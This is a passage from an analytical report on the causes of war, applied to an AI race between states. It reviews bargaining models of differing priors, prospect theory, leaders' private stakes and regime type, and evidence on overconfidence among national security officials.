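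Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, gave the fullest version of the reply that such disagreement is really private information. They asked what differing priors could represent other than the effects of education, culture and experience, which a modeller can treat as information. They thought explaining war by differing priors was nearly as empty as saying that states fight because they like to.

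They supported this with an example of six equally likely situations, where A would win a war only in the first two. The true situation is number 2. A's officials can tell that it is either 2 or 6, so they put A's chance of winning at one half. B's officials, who have different training and experience, can tell only that it is 2, 5 or 6, so they put A's chance at one third. Both governments then learn that it is not 6. A is now certain of victory, while B rates A's chance at one half. Their disagreement has widened from one sixth to one half, although both started from the same prior and reasoned perfectly.

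The example shows that a disagreement over shared evidence does not prove that either side is biased. An observer who saw only the two final estimates might well conclude that A was overconfident. Fey and Ramsay accept that their framework has a limit, though. If both governments share a prior, know each other to be rational, and know that one must lose and that a better alternative exists, they will not fight a wasteful war. Once their disagreement is common knowledge, it can no longer explain the fighting.

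Fey and Ramsay later proved an equivalence that weakens the reply. A modeller can rewrite any finite game in which players share a prior but process information badly as one in which they reason well from different priors and make the same choices. The reverse is also possible. They called the choice between the two versions largely a matter of taste. But the equivalence is between bias and differing priors, and does not extend to ordinary private information. Smith and Stam (2006) answered in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that their own approach was useful for studying how states with divergent beliefs settle their disagreements during a war.

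Leaders' behaviour can partly show which explanation is right. A leader whose optimism rests on private information should become less confident when a well-informed rival refuses to back down, while a leader with a fixed prior or a bias need not. Fearon found no clear case of a government revising its view of military strength in this way, which is some evidence for bias or differing priors.

### Misreading a rival's actions

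Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, use "misperception", a word that often refers to bias, for something that can happen to a perfectly rational government. They distinguish mistrust (uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities) from misperception (imperfect observation of its actions) and misunderstanding (uncertainty about what the rival has seen, or how much it trusts you). American and Chinese officials illustrated misunderstanding in 2022, when each side said its own policy on Taiwan had not changed. Most Americans thought a visit to the island by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, was consistent with the status quo, while China saw a significant escalation.

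Their basic model is a security dilemma, in which each government acts either dovishly or hawkishly. Each gets 1 if both are doves and 0 if both are hawks. A hawk that meets a dove gets g, which is less than 1, and the dove loses l. Some governments are "bad" and always act as hawks. A normal government that expects other normal governments to be doves will be one itself if

(1 - μ)(1 - g) ≥ μ·l,

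where μ is the probability that its rival is bad. If g is 0.5 and l is 1, it stays dovish only while μ is at most one third. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that the analysis is the same whether μ is accurate or a government holds that belief for some other reason, as long as both sides know what it is. A prejudice against the rival can therefore enter the model as a higher μ, and it always pushes towards conflict.

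When the governments play repeatedly and neither knows what the other has observed, one misread action can set off a long or even permanent spiral of conflict. Earlier work on the single-round game concluded that such tragic conflicts, between states that would both prefer peace, should make up a small share of all conflicts, particularly as information improves. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in the repeated game, the probability of tragic conflicts can remain substantial even as the chance of a misperception approaches zero. A plausible reason is that a government that rarely misreads its rival has good grounds to believe an apparent attack is real. Better monitoring of AI projects would then make false alarms rarer, but not necessarily less damaging.

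### Losses and the reference point

Prospect theory leaves beliefs alone and changes how a leader values the possible outcomes. He counts gains and losses from a reference point, weighs losses more heavily, and may gamble to avoid them. The theory also has people distort probabilities, a part that the calculations below leave aside. With the parameters that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave in 1992, the value function is

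v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(-x) = -2.25·x^0.88 for a loss of x.

With a factor of 2.25, a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Because the exponent is below 1, each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before, which makes a gamble attractive to someone who otherwise faces a certain loss.

Suppose that a leader can settle for 0.5 of a prize worth 1, or fight a war that he would win with probability 0.58 at a cost of 0.1. The war is worth 0.48 on average, so a risk-neutral leader settles. Now suppose that the leader's reference point is the whole prize. The settlement is a loss of 0.5, with a value of -1.22. Victory would still leave him 0.1 short, because of the cost of the war, and defeat would leave him 1.1 short. The value of war is therefore

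-2.25 × (0.58 × 0.1^0.88 + 0.42 × 1.1^0.88) = -1.20.

He narrowly prefers to fight. The same leader facing the same odds chooses differently if his reference point is lower.

| Reference point | Value of settling for 0.5 | Value of war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | -0.34 | Settle |
| 0.7 | -0.55 | -0.64 | Settle |
| 1 | -1.22 | -1.20 | Fight |

A leader switches from settling to gambling when his reference point rises to about 0.8. Being in the domain of losses is not enough to make him gamble. If he regards 0.7 as rightfully his, he experiences the settlement as a loss but still accepts it, because defeat would be a far larger loss.

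If a leader claims the whole prize, every outcome is a loss to him, so the extra weight on losses, a factor of 2.25, multiplies the value of both options and cannot affect his choice. His preference for war comes from the exponent rather than from the weight he puts on losses. When the reference point is 0.5, the extra weight on losses favours peace. Without it, war would be worth -0.01, almost as much as the settlement.

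A leader who rejects 0.5 might still accept a better offer, such as 0.52 in this example. If his rival also claims the whole prize and values outcomes in the same way, the leader needs at least 0.51 and the rival at least 0.35. The bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.14, but a settlement is still possible. If war cost each side only 0.03, they would need about 0.59 and 0.43, which add up to more than the prize, so no settlement would satisfy both.

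*Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* (Maresca 2025), a working paper, proves the general result that if each side's reference point is the whole prize, and the exponent or the weighting of probabilities departs at all from the standard model, there are positive costs of war low enough to leave no bargaining range. This happens even though neither side is hiding information or would break an agreement. With an exponent of 0.83, a loss weight of 1.5, costs of 0.1 and a modest distortion of probabilities, the range disappears whenever A's chance of winning is between roughly one third and two thirds.

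This result depends partly on how the model treats the cost of war. Maresca subtracts it separately instead of including it in the gain or loss. Doing the same in the example above, with costs of 0.1, shrinks the range from 0.14 to less than 0.01. There is no obvious way to tell which version better describes a head of government.

An earlier paper, *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* (Butler, 2007), added prospect theory's value function and probability weighting to Fearon's model and compared four kinds of reference point. A state might measure gains and losses from what its power entitles it to, from an equal division, from some version of the status quo, or from having everything. A state's bargaining behaviour depended on both its own reference point and the other side's. Butler likewise found that bargaining could fail even when both sides had complete and perfect information.

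The theory predicts little until the reference point is known, and a power shift creates several plausible ones. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4. A may feel entitled to a 0.7 share because its power supports that today, while B already counts on the 0.6 share that its power will support tomorrow. These claims add up to 1.3, so they can't both be met. If A has accepted its decline, or B does not yet count on its rise, the claims are compatible. An analyst who chooses the reference point after the crisis can therefore explain either war or peace, which makes the theory unfalsifiable in the way Debs and Monteiro warned about.

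Formal work on deterrence found similar trouble with simple claims about leaders and losses. In *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo*, Carlson and Dacey (2006) modelled a challenger who is unsure of a defender's preferences while his position gets worse. They tested two common claims about how he behaves when he values the status quo positively or negatively. Under some conditions, both claims were false. The challenger's choice also depended on how the status quo compared with the other possible outcomes. In *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes in the Value* (2008), they reported that the decision to threaten can be very sensitive to small changes in how the challenger values the status quo. The result in the example above is similarly sensitive because the two values, -1.20 and -1.22, are so close.

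### Decline as a loss

There is still some reason to apply prospect theory to preventive war, because a declining state has an obvious loss to fear. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy had already argued that the preventive motive arises when leaders perceive decline and fear its consequences. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought that politicians would rarely risk everything now for a speculative long-term gain. Levy replied that people tend to accept risks when they face losses, that leaders take excessive risks to keep what they have, and that in a crisis they often find all their options bad. People also seem to discount future gains more heavily than future losses, so distant decline matters more in today's decision. Levy's example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, when Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline and saw their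 opportunities disappearing.

British leaders in the 1930s, by comparison, expected Germany's rapid growth in power to be temporary, and Levy treats this expectation as critical to their choice of appeasement. A purely rational model can also explain why Britain and Japan acted differently, since a lasting decline does more harm than a temporary one. The Japanese case is therefore consistent with leaders taking risks to avoid losses, but does not prove that they did. To show that loss aversion mattered, a historian would have to find that Japanese leaders accepted odds that a risk-neutral government with the same expectations would have refused.

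The example is also hard to apply to a real crisis. The leader in it can settle for a sure 0.5, but Levy notes that inaction in the face of decline is a gamble too. Nobody knows how far the decline will go or what the stronger rival will demand. A leader who takes risks to avoid losses could therefore prefer to wait and hope, especially if war were certain to bring heavy losses.

### What disclosure could change

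These models differ on what would happen if two governments let each other inspect their AI programmes. If private information causes the danger, credible disclosure should make their estimates converge, though the example of the six situations shows that partial disclosure can first widen the gap. Governments with differing priors could study the same inspection report and still disagree. Their estimates would converge only as events favoured one view over the other, and in Smith and Stam's model those events include battles.

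If a leader wrongly expects his chance of winning to fall to 0.1 and the inspectors persuade him that it will fall only to 0.4, disclosure prevents a war. Disclosure remains dangerous if he had underestimated the decline.

A leader who gambles to avoid a loss may have no false belief to correct. Maresca concludes that revealing private information will fail in such a case and that mediators should instead try to change the reference point from which the leader measures losses. For a declining AI power, this might mean a settlement, such as guaranteed access to advanced chips, that its leader could see as keeping the country's existing position even if its share of world computing power still fell. This leads to the fairly distinctive prediction that two settlements of equal material value would have different chances of acceptance, depending on the leader's reference point.

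*Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* examines the conventional view that deterring a state from acting is easier than compelling it to act. Expected utility theory supports this view only if some outside factor makes the two situations differ systematically. Prospect theory predicts the difference without such a factor, because people resist giving up what they already count as theirs. A threat to sabotage an AI project should therefore work better before a rival has started than after it has spent years building the data centres.

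## Models and records of leaders with private stakes in war

A leader can know the odds exactly, have no special fear of loss, and still choose a war that is bad for his country because he personally gains more or loses less from it than the country does. Fearon set this possibility aside, but others have since added it to the bargaining model. Private stakes turn out to prevent some wars as well as cause others.

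### Political bias and payments for peace

In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli (2007) measured a leader's private interest in war as "political bias", which is his share of what the country would gain divided by his share of what it puts at risk. A ruler who would receive 10 per cent of the spoils but owns 5 per cent of the wealth at risk has a bias of 2. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country as a whole would. Gains can include prestige, power or an easier re-election as well as money. A leader who would lose office after a defeat can have a bias below 1.

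In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each country 10, and the winner also takes 40 from the loser. An attacker therefore expects to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and to lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. An unbiased leader stays at peace, but one with bias b attacks if 20b > 30, that is, if b is above 1.5.

The threatened country can offer a payment to prevent the attack. If its leader is unbiased, it will pay up to 10, its expected net loss from war. The attacker's leader counts the expected gain of 20 in full but divides the expected loss of 30 by his bias, b, so he will accept no less than 20 - 30/b.

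| Bias of the attacker's leader | Least he accepts | Most the other side pays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 10 | Peace without payment |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | Payment keeps the peace |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | Payment just keeps the peace |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10 | War |

In the last row, war happens even though both sides know the odds and would keep any agreement they made. The attacker's leader gives so little weight to his country's losses that the other side would have to pay him more than it expects to lose by fighting. Bias on the threatened side also matters. A leader there with a bias of 1.25 would not start a war himself, but he would pay no more than 5, and an attacker with a bias of 3 would then fight.

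Jackson and Morelli proved that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war, provided the recipient can commit to peace afterwards. They suggested that this could explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased. Peace in their account depends on the absence of bias rather than on democracy, so two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war. The commitment condition seriously limits how far the result applies to preventive war, which even an unbiased leader may start.

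In the milder version of the two-period example, where A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4, war today is worth 1.3 to the country and peace is worth up to 1.5. But A's leader might value what he wins in war more than the same share gained by settlement, perhaps because victory would make him a national hero. If he values it 20 per cent more, war is worth 1.2 × 1.4 - 0.1 = 1.58 to him, and he attacks even if B offers all of today's prize. He would also attack if he valued it more than about 14 per cent more.

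This bonus applies only to what the leader wins by fighting, whereas leaders in Jackson and Morelli's model value a rival's payments as highly as spoils. If A's leader got as much credit for a diplomatic triumph as for a military one, peace would be worth up to 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 to him, and he would settle instead of fighting. A rival trying to buy off a biased leader therefore needs to know whether he values the gains themselves or winning them in war.

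The rising state's leader can also make war more likely. If B's leader puts the same 20 per cent bonus on winnings from war, he will demand at least 0.62 of tomorrow's prize instead of 0.5. That leaves A with at most 0.38, so peace is worth at most 1.38 to A. A's leader then needs a bonus of only about 6 per cent to attack.

### Concessions that strengthen the recipient and hawks who pay

Paying more can be worse than paying less when the recipient cannot commit to peace. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the winner takes only 10 per cent of the loser's wealth and the attacker's leader has a bias of 4. A payment of 10 would raise his chance of winning from one half to three quarters, so he would take the money and attack anyway. A payment of 8 that barely changed the odds would prevent the war. Conceding advanced chips carries more of this danger than conceding money if chips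 quickly increase military strength.

Citizens may still want a biased leader, because he can extract payments that an unbiased one could not. In the first example above, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 receives 10 from an unbiased neighbour without fighting. If both countries choose such leaders, they go to war. The strategy is also risky when the value of victory is uncertain. Suppose that the winner will take either 40 or 60 per cent of the loser's wealth, and the country must choose its leader before finding out which. A leader with a bias of 2 accepts a payment in both cases. One with a bias of 3 extracts more if the figure is 40 per cent, but if it is 60 per cent he wants more than the neighbour will pay, and war follows. The country does better on average with the more hawkish leader if the lower figure is more than 80 per cent likely, so it would knowingly accept a risk of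 war of up to one in five. Estimates of what an AI lead is worth vary far more widely than the two figures in this example.

*Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a leader who remains in power for a long time. It finds that a country that can choose its leader will choose one biased towards war, and that war sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay. Several years of successful bargaining with such a leader are therefore weak evidence that he will keep accepting bargains.

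### Leaders who could lose office

Many leaders care more about staying in power than about the spoils of war. How this affects their decision to go to war depends on when they expect to lose power. The table uses the earlier two-period example and subtracts 0.5 from the payoff of A's leader if that leader loses office, in the same units as the prize.

| A's leader | Value of war today | Most that peace can give if p2 = 0.4 | Most that peace can give if p2 = 0.1 |
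|---|---|---|---|
| Has no private stake | 1.3 | 1.5: peace is possible | 1.2: A attacks |
| Loses office only if defeated | 1.15 | 1.5: peace is possible | 1.2: peace is possible |
| Loses office unless he wins a war | 1.15 | 1.0: A attacks | 0.7: A attacks |

A leader who is safe in peacetime but would fall after a defeat has a 0.3 chance of losing a further 0.5, which lowers the value of war to him by 0.15. That is just enough to deter him from a preventive war that a leader acting purely for the country would start. He would no longer be deterred if the loss of office subtracted less than about 0.33. The deterrent also weakens as his odds of winning improve. With a 0.9 chance of winning today, the expected penalty would be only 0.05, and he would attack.

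Selectorate theory explains why some leaders have more to fear from defeat than others. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in power. A dictator with a small coalition can keep its members loyal with money and privileges even after a lost war. A democratic leader has too many supporters to reward individually, so he depends more on results that everybody shares, such as victory or prosperity. In Jackson and Morelli's summary of the version that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors published in 2003, democratic leaders therefore lose relatively more from defeat, which generally makes them less prone to war. The mechanism works only if supporters can recognise a defeat and blame the leader for it, but covert sabotage of a rival's AI project might fail without the public learning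 of it.

The same threat of removal has the opposite effect on a leader who expects to lose office anyway. Only victory can save him, so he has a reason to fight even if he estimates the odds correctly. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. In the milder case, he attacks if his chance of keeping office in peacetime is below 30 per cent, assuming that victory would save him and defeat would not.

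The gamble arises because voters have difficulty controlling leaders. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analysed this problem formally and argued that it is particularly hard to hold a chief executive to his constituents' wishes in foreign interventions, because he is likely to know much more than they do. Constituents can see how a war ends more easily than they can see whether it was a sensible risk. If they punish every bad result, a leader whose war is going badly has little reason to stop, since he would lose his job after either a poor settlement or a worse defeat. A harsher penalty would deter him from starting the war, but it would give him more reason to continue once he was losing.

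In a diversionary war, a leader in trouble at home starts a confrontation because people tend to rally behind their government when it faces a foreign enemy. He need not win, or even fight, as long as the confrontation raises his support for long enough to matter. He does need a suitable opponent and a public that does not see through the manoeuvre. A limited public clash often serves him better than a full-scale war, whose losses could destroy the support it produced. In an AI crisis, a leader with this motive would have more use for a televised ultimatum or a visible strike than for secret sabotage, which the public would not see. He would also have to consider the audience cost of making a threat and then backing down.

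### Evidence from leaders and regimes

The political scientist Hein Goemans used the idea of gambling to explain how wars end, particularly the First World War. He argued that leaders of regimes between democracy and full dictatorship, such as imperial Germany, faced severe punishment even for a modest defeat. Their repression made losing office dangerous, but it was not strong enough to suppress the opposition after a disappointing peace. When the war went badly, they had reason to fight on for gains large enough to satisfy people at home. German leaders did keep ambitious aims late in the war, although for much of that time they may also have believed they could still win.

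Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans then used data on leaders' tenure to test whether insecurity produces conflict. They first found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start international crises, contrary to the simple version of diversionary theory. In later work they distinguished leaders who feared removal by force, such as a coup, from those who faced removal by regular means, such as an election. Only the first group was more likely to start conflicts. This fits what each group stands to lose, since leaders who are voted out can usually retire in safety, while those overthrown by force often face exile, prison or death.

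Other statistical studies of diversion have produced mixed results, partly because researchers measure domestic trouble in different ways. Unemployment, low approval and street protests do not threaten every leader equally. Rivals may also avoid provoking a government that has an obvious motive to fight. If they do, a leader who wanted a confrontation gets no opportunity for one, and the data will understate leaders' willingness to fight.

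Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 shows how hard it can be to interpret a single case. The ruling junta was unpopular and faced a large protest in Buenos Aires only days before the invasion, and crowds then celebrated the landing. But Argentina had claimed the islands for generations, planning had begun months earlier, and the junta did not expect Britain to fight for them. Domestic trouble probably made the invasion more attractive, and the junta's mistake about Britain made it seem low-risk. The junta's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of the defeat.

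Differences among dictatorships offer a broader test of whether accountability restrains leaders. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks used new measures of regime type to compare how often different kinds of authoritarian regime start conflicts. She argued that insiders in some dictatorships can hold a leader to account, as voters do in democracies, but that the effect depends on who the insiders are. Civilian officials tend to be sceptical of military force, and the officers behind a junta less so. In a personalist regime, nobody can reliably restrain or remove the ruler, and men inclined to use force are more likely to gain power. Weeks found that dictatorships varied substantially in how often they started conflicts, and that civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

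Because this result holds among authoritarian regimes, it supports the role of accountability more strongly than a comparison between democracies and dictatorships could. In a roundtable on Weeks's book *Dictators at War and Peace* held by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, one participant argued that her findings challenge the assumption, common in American foreign policy since the Cold War, that dictatorships are inherently belligerent.

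It is less certain that the type of regime causes the conflict. Military rule is more likely to emerge in states that face threats to their territory, so those threats could produce both the junta and the conflicts. The statistical link between military rule and starting conflicts can disappear once researchers account for these threats. Personalist leaders differ from others in more than the absence of punishment. They may also be overconfident or hear less bad news from subordinates, so a correlation between personalist rule and conflict cannot show how much of the danger comes from private stakes.

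There is some evidence that technology makes this difference between regimes more important. Among states that could build nuclear weapons but have not, personalist dictatorships start more conflicts than other regimes. The parallel with AI is loose because AI has no threshold as clear as a nuclear bomb.

### What would count as a private stake in an AI crisis

A leader who has staked his reputation on national leadership in AI may lose something personally if a rival country pulls ahead. An American executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Xi Jinping has led sessions on AI of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body. These statements do not show that either country's leader would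 accept a greater risk of war to protect his reputation.

Reputation could also favour peace. In the milder version of the example, A's leader would attack if he would lose 0.29 or more from being overtaken and only victory would prevent that loss. But outsiders find it difficult to tell who is ahead in AI, so a leader might protect his reputation more easily by denying that anyone had overtaken him. The denial would be less credible after a rival had publicly demonstrated a new weapon.

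American presidents face electoral incentives that Chinese leaders do not. Their elections come on a fixed calendar, and they cannot win a third. A first-term president who is likely to lose has the strongest electoral reason to gamble. A second-term president has less to gain or lose personally at the polls, though he may still care about his party and his place in history. China removed its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi faces no national election, but he could still fear removal by senior party members or the army. Outsiders cannot tell how easily these groups could remove him, so they cannot tell how far China under Xi has moved from Weeks's civilian regimes towards her personalist ones. Using either regime type to predict his conduct in an AI crisis is therefore conjecture.

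Family and party investments are easier to investigate in the United States than in China. US presidents must publish annual financial disclosures, although the main criminal law on conflicts of interest does not apply to them. Senior Chinese officials report family assets to the party, which does not publish the reports. This lack of public records is not evidence that Chinese leaders have fewer private interests. Even a documented holding would not show whether its owner had more to gain from war or peace. Shares in a domestic AI company might rise if sabotage crippled its foreign competitor, but they would probably fall if retaliation hit the company's data centres. An owner who expected retaliation would have a financial reason to keep the peace. Whole industries and agencies may also profit from preparing for a war that never comes, but their interests are a separate problem of coalitions.

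## Tests of overconfidence among officials and wargame players

A leader with a private stake in war can choose it while judging the odds correctly, whereas an overconfident leader misjudges them. In the two-period example, false beliefs made war more likely only if leaders tended to overestimate their current odds or underestimate their future ones. Researchers have tested whether people tend to be overconfident or underconfident, first with students and volunteers and more recently with nearly two thousand officials.

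### Three errors under one name

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three errors that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation means overrating your own performance or chance of success. Overplacement means wrongly ranking yourself above other people. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is right. Psychologists often test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right figure less than half the time.

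The three errors often do not occur together. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy attribute this to limited information rather than vanity. People know little about their own performance and even less about other people's, so they shift both guesses towards what they expected beforehand, and shift the guess about others further. Suppose a student expects a score of 5 out of 10 on a quiz where everyone in fact scores 2. She might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, so she overestimates her own score but still thinks she did worse than they did.

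Overplacement is the most directly relevant form of overconfidence because a state's chance of winning a war depends on its strength relative to its rival's. Crippling a rival's AI industry is hard, so on this theory a government might overrate its ability to do so while also thinking that the rival would be better at it. Overprecision makes leaders too sure of the outcome they already expect, whether that is victory or defeat.

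### Positive illusions and why they might pay

People tend to exaggerate their own qualities, overrate their control over events, and underestimate their exposure to risk. Psychologists call these tendencies "positive illusions." In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argued that these illusions are normal in healthy people and help to cause wars by making leaders overrate their chances. He compared two crises that led to war (1914 and Vietnam) with two that did not (Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962). Including the peaceful cases helps because historians easily find overconfidence once a war has gone badly. But four crises are too few to separate the effect of illusions from the effects of other differences between the cases.

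*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) uses a model to show why evolution might not have removed illusions, even if they lead to harmful mistakes. Two individuals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each makes a claim if he thinks he is the stronger, but he misjudges his rival's strength by a fixed amount, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. An overconfident individual also overrates his own strength.

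Suppose someone overrates himself by exactly as much as he misjudges his rival. When he overrates the rival, the two errors cancel, so he sees correctly who is stronger and never gives up a contest he would have won. When he underrates the rival, the errors add up, and he challenges some opponents who will beat him. Someone who judges himself accurately but misjudges rivals in the same way gives up some contests he would have won and enters fewer that he would lose.

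In a population of overconfident individuals, each extra contest that overconfidence wins is worth r - c/2, because the weaker rival puts up a fight half the time. Each extra hopeless fight costs c. When the errors are small, the two kinds of contest are about equally common, so overconfidence pays if

r - c/2 > c, or r > 1.5c.

Johnson and Fowler found that above this threshold only an overconfident population is stable. When r is less than a third of c, underconfidence does better. Between the two thresholds, several outcomes are possible. In a version where errors vary in size, overconfidence prevails once r exceeds about 0.7c. That threshold falls to 0.45c if the winner's losses are only a fifth of the loser's.

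The two individuals in this model cannot divide the resource, so the model leaves out the bargain that makes war puzzling in Fearon's account. It also describes which strategies do best on average over many contests, while a war between nuclear powers might allow no second attempt. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have kept a bias that has become harmful as conflict has grown more destructive. The model shows how overconfidence could have evolved, but it does not show that today's leaders are overconfident.

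The most relevant prediction of Johnson and Fowler's model is that overconfidence grows with uncertainty. They expect it to be especially common in international relations, with novel technologies and with untested enemies, if the prize is large enough relative to the cost. If the cost is too large, the same uncertainty produces excessive fear. A race for advanced AI has all three kinds of uncertainty, but leaders could disagree enormously about the prize and the cost. The model also doesn't specify whether a leader's bias would adjust to the current crisis or reflect the past contests in which the leader, or the human species, acquired it.

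### Expectations and attacks in a wargame

Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues (2006) tested the link between confidence and aggression in *Overconfidence in Wargames*. About 200 volunteers played in pairs, each leading an imaginary country in a dispute over newly discovered diamonds. Before starting, they predicted where they would rank among all the players. The average prediction was well above the middle rank, which would have been the average if everyone had predicted accurately. Players who expected to rank higher were more likely to launch unprovoked attacks. Men predicted higher ranks than women did and attacked more often.

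The researchers also measured testosterone in the players' saliva. Players with more testosterone expected to do better, but this relationship disappeared within each sex. The experiment therefore could not separate the hormone's effect from the effects of other differences between the sexes.

Later studies give little reason to include testosterone in the explanation. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, a large randomised trial in men, found no effect on eight preferences, including willingness to compete and risk aversion, but none of the eight was overconfidence. Other researchers have used the ratio of index to ring finger length as a rough marker of testosterone exposure before birth. Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016), in *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio*, found that men with signs of high exposure were more overconfident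 about a reasoning test when unpaid and less overconfident when paid. *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure* linked overconfidence in men to low exposure.

The wargame's main result is a correlation between expecting to win and attacking. This fits the bargaining model, but the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so some players may have expected a high rank because they already planned to attack. The players were also volunteers who did not risk lives, political office or retaliation outside the game.

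### Friedman's survey of 1,894 officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, ran by far the largest public test of overprecision among officials. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three quarters were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes more than 90 per cent took part, so the results are unlikely to reflect only people who enjoy such exercises.

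Each official estimated the likelihood that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, and some were forecasts. The officials made 63,130 judgments. Statements that they rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

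Friedman compared the officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and with members of the public who took one of the War College surveys online.

| Stated probability | True for officials | True for Good Judgment Project | True for online respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The comparison with the online respondents is fairer than the one with the tournament, because the online respondents answered the same questions as a class of officials, while the tournament used different ones. It suggests that a career in national security does little to improve this skill. *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, a summary from Dartmouth, Friedman's university, reports that he also found similar biases in students and financial professionals.

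Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than 0.250. The statements officials thought more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96 per cent of officials.

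The two-period example shows how this habit could lead to war. The declining state attacks if its leader thinks its chance of winning tomorrow will be below 0.2. Statements that officials rated 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. If a leader's estimate of 0.1 were equally wrong, the true chance would be 0.32. Peace would then be worth up to 1.42 and war only 1.3, so he would attack by mistake. Excessive certainty pushes estimates toward 0 or 1, so it usually adds wars when the threshold is as low as 0.2. If the declining state had a 0.9 chance of winning today, however, the threshold would be 0.6. A leader who put tomorrow's chance at 0.7 when it was really 0.55 would keep the peace even though war was worth more to his state.

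### A tilt towards whatever the question proposes

The officials' estimates were less accurate when they thought a statement was probably true than when they thought it was probably false. To test whether his wording caused this, Friedman gave different officials opposite versions of 280 questions. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 per cent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. The sum averaged 110 per cent and exceeded 100 per cent for 244 of the 280 questions.

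Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives, meaning a tendency to believe false statements. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. He thinks the bias may contribute to threat inflation and to wars in which both sides expect to win.

If the bias carries over to AI, officials will overestimate the chance that a cyberattack would cripple a rival's project when asked about it, and likewise the chance that the project will soon leave their country defenceless. Together, these errors are dangerous because they make officials too confident about attacking now and too alarmed about the future. But the bias does not inherently favour war, since officials asked about the chance that the attack will fail, or that the rival's project will stall, should overestimate those outcomes too. Whoever words the question therefore has some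 influence over the answer. Friedman recommends that analysts estimate the chances of several competing possibilities at once. American analysts failed to do this in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, though the tubes were actually for rockets.

### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been badly overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. It included a graph of the results. These officials scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 scored by the 643 officials who did not see the text. The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest but useful gain from a text that took two minutes to read on average.

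Greater caution, rather than greater knowledge, accounted for 91 per cent of the improvement. Even after reading the text, the officials had a worse average score than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted a month, or until a crisis. Other researchers have tested longer courses. Friedman reports that a set of six videos improved intelligence analysts' judgments in a study by Megan Kelly and David Mandel, and that an hour of online training helped volunteers in the Good Judgment Project.

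Like disclosure, training could prevent some wars but cause others, by making a leader doubt an accurate forecast that his rival would stay weak.

### Analysts who were too cautious

Studies of real intelligence reports, which Friedman summarises, had different results. Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them systematically underconfident. Nicholas Miller studied 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that the early ones were quite overconfident but the later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 American forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

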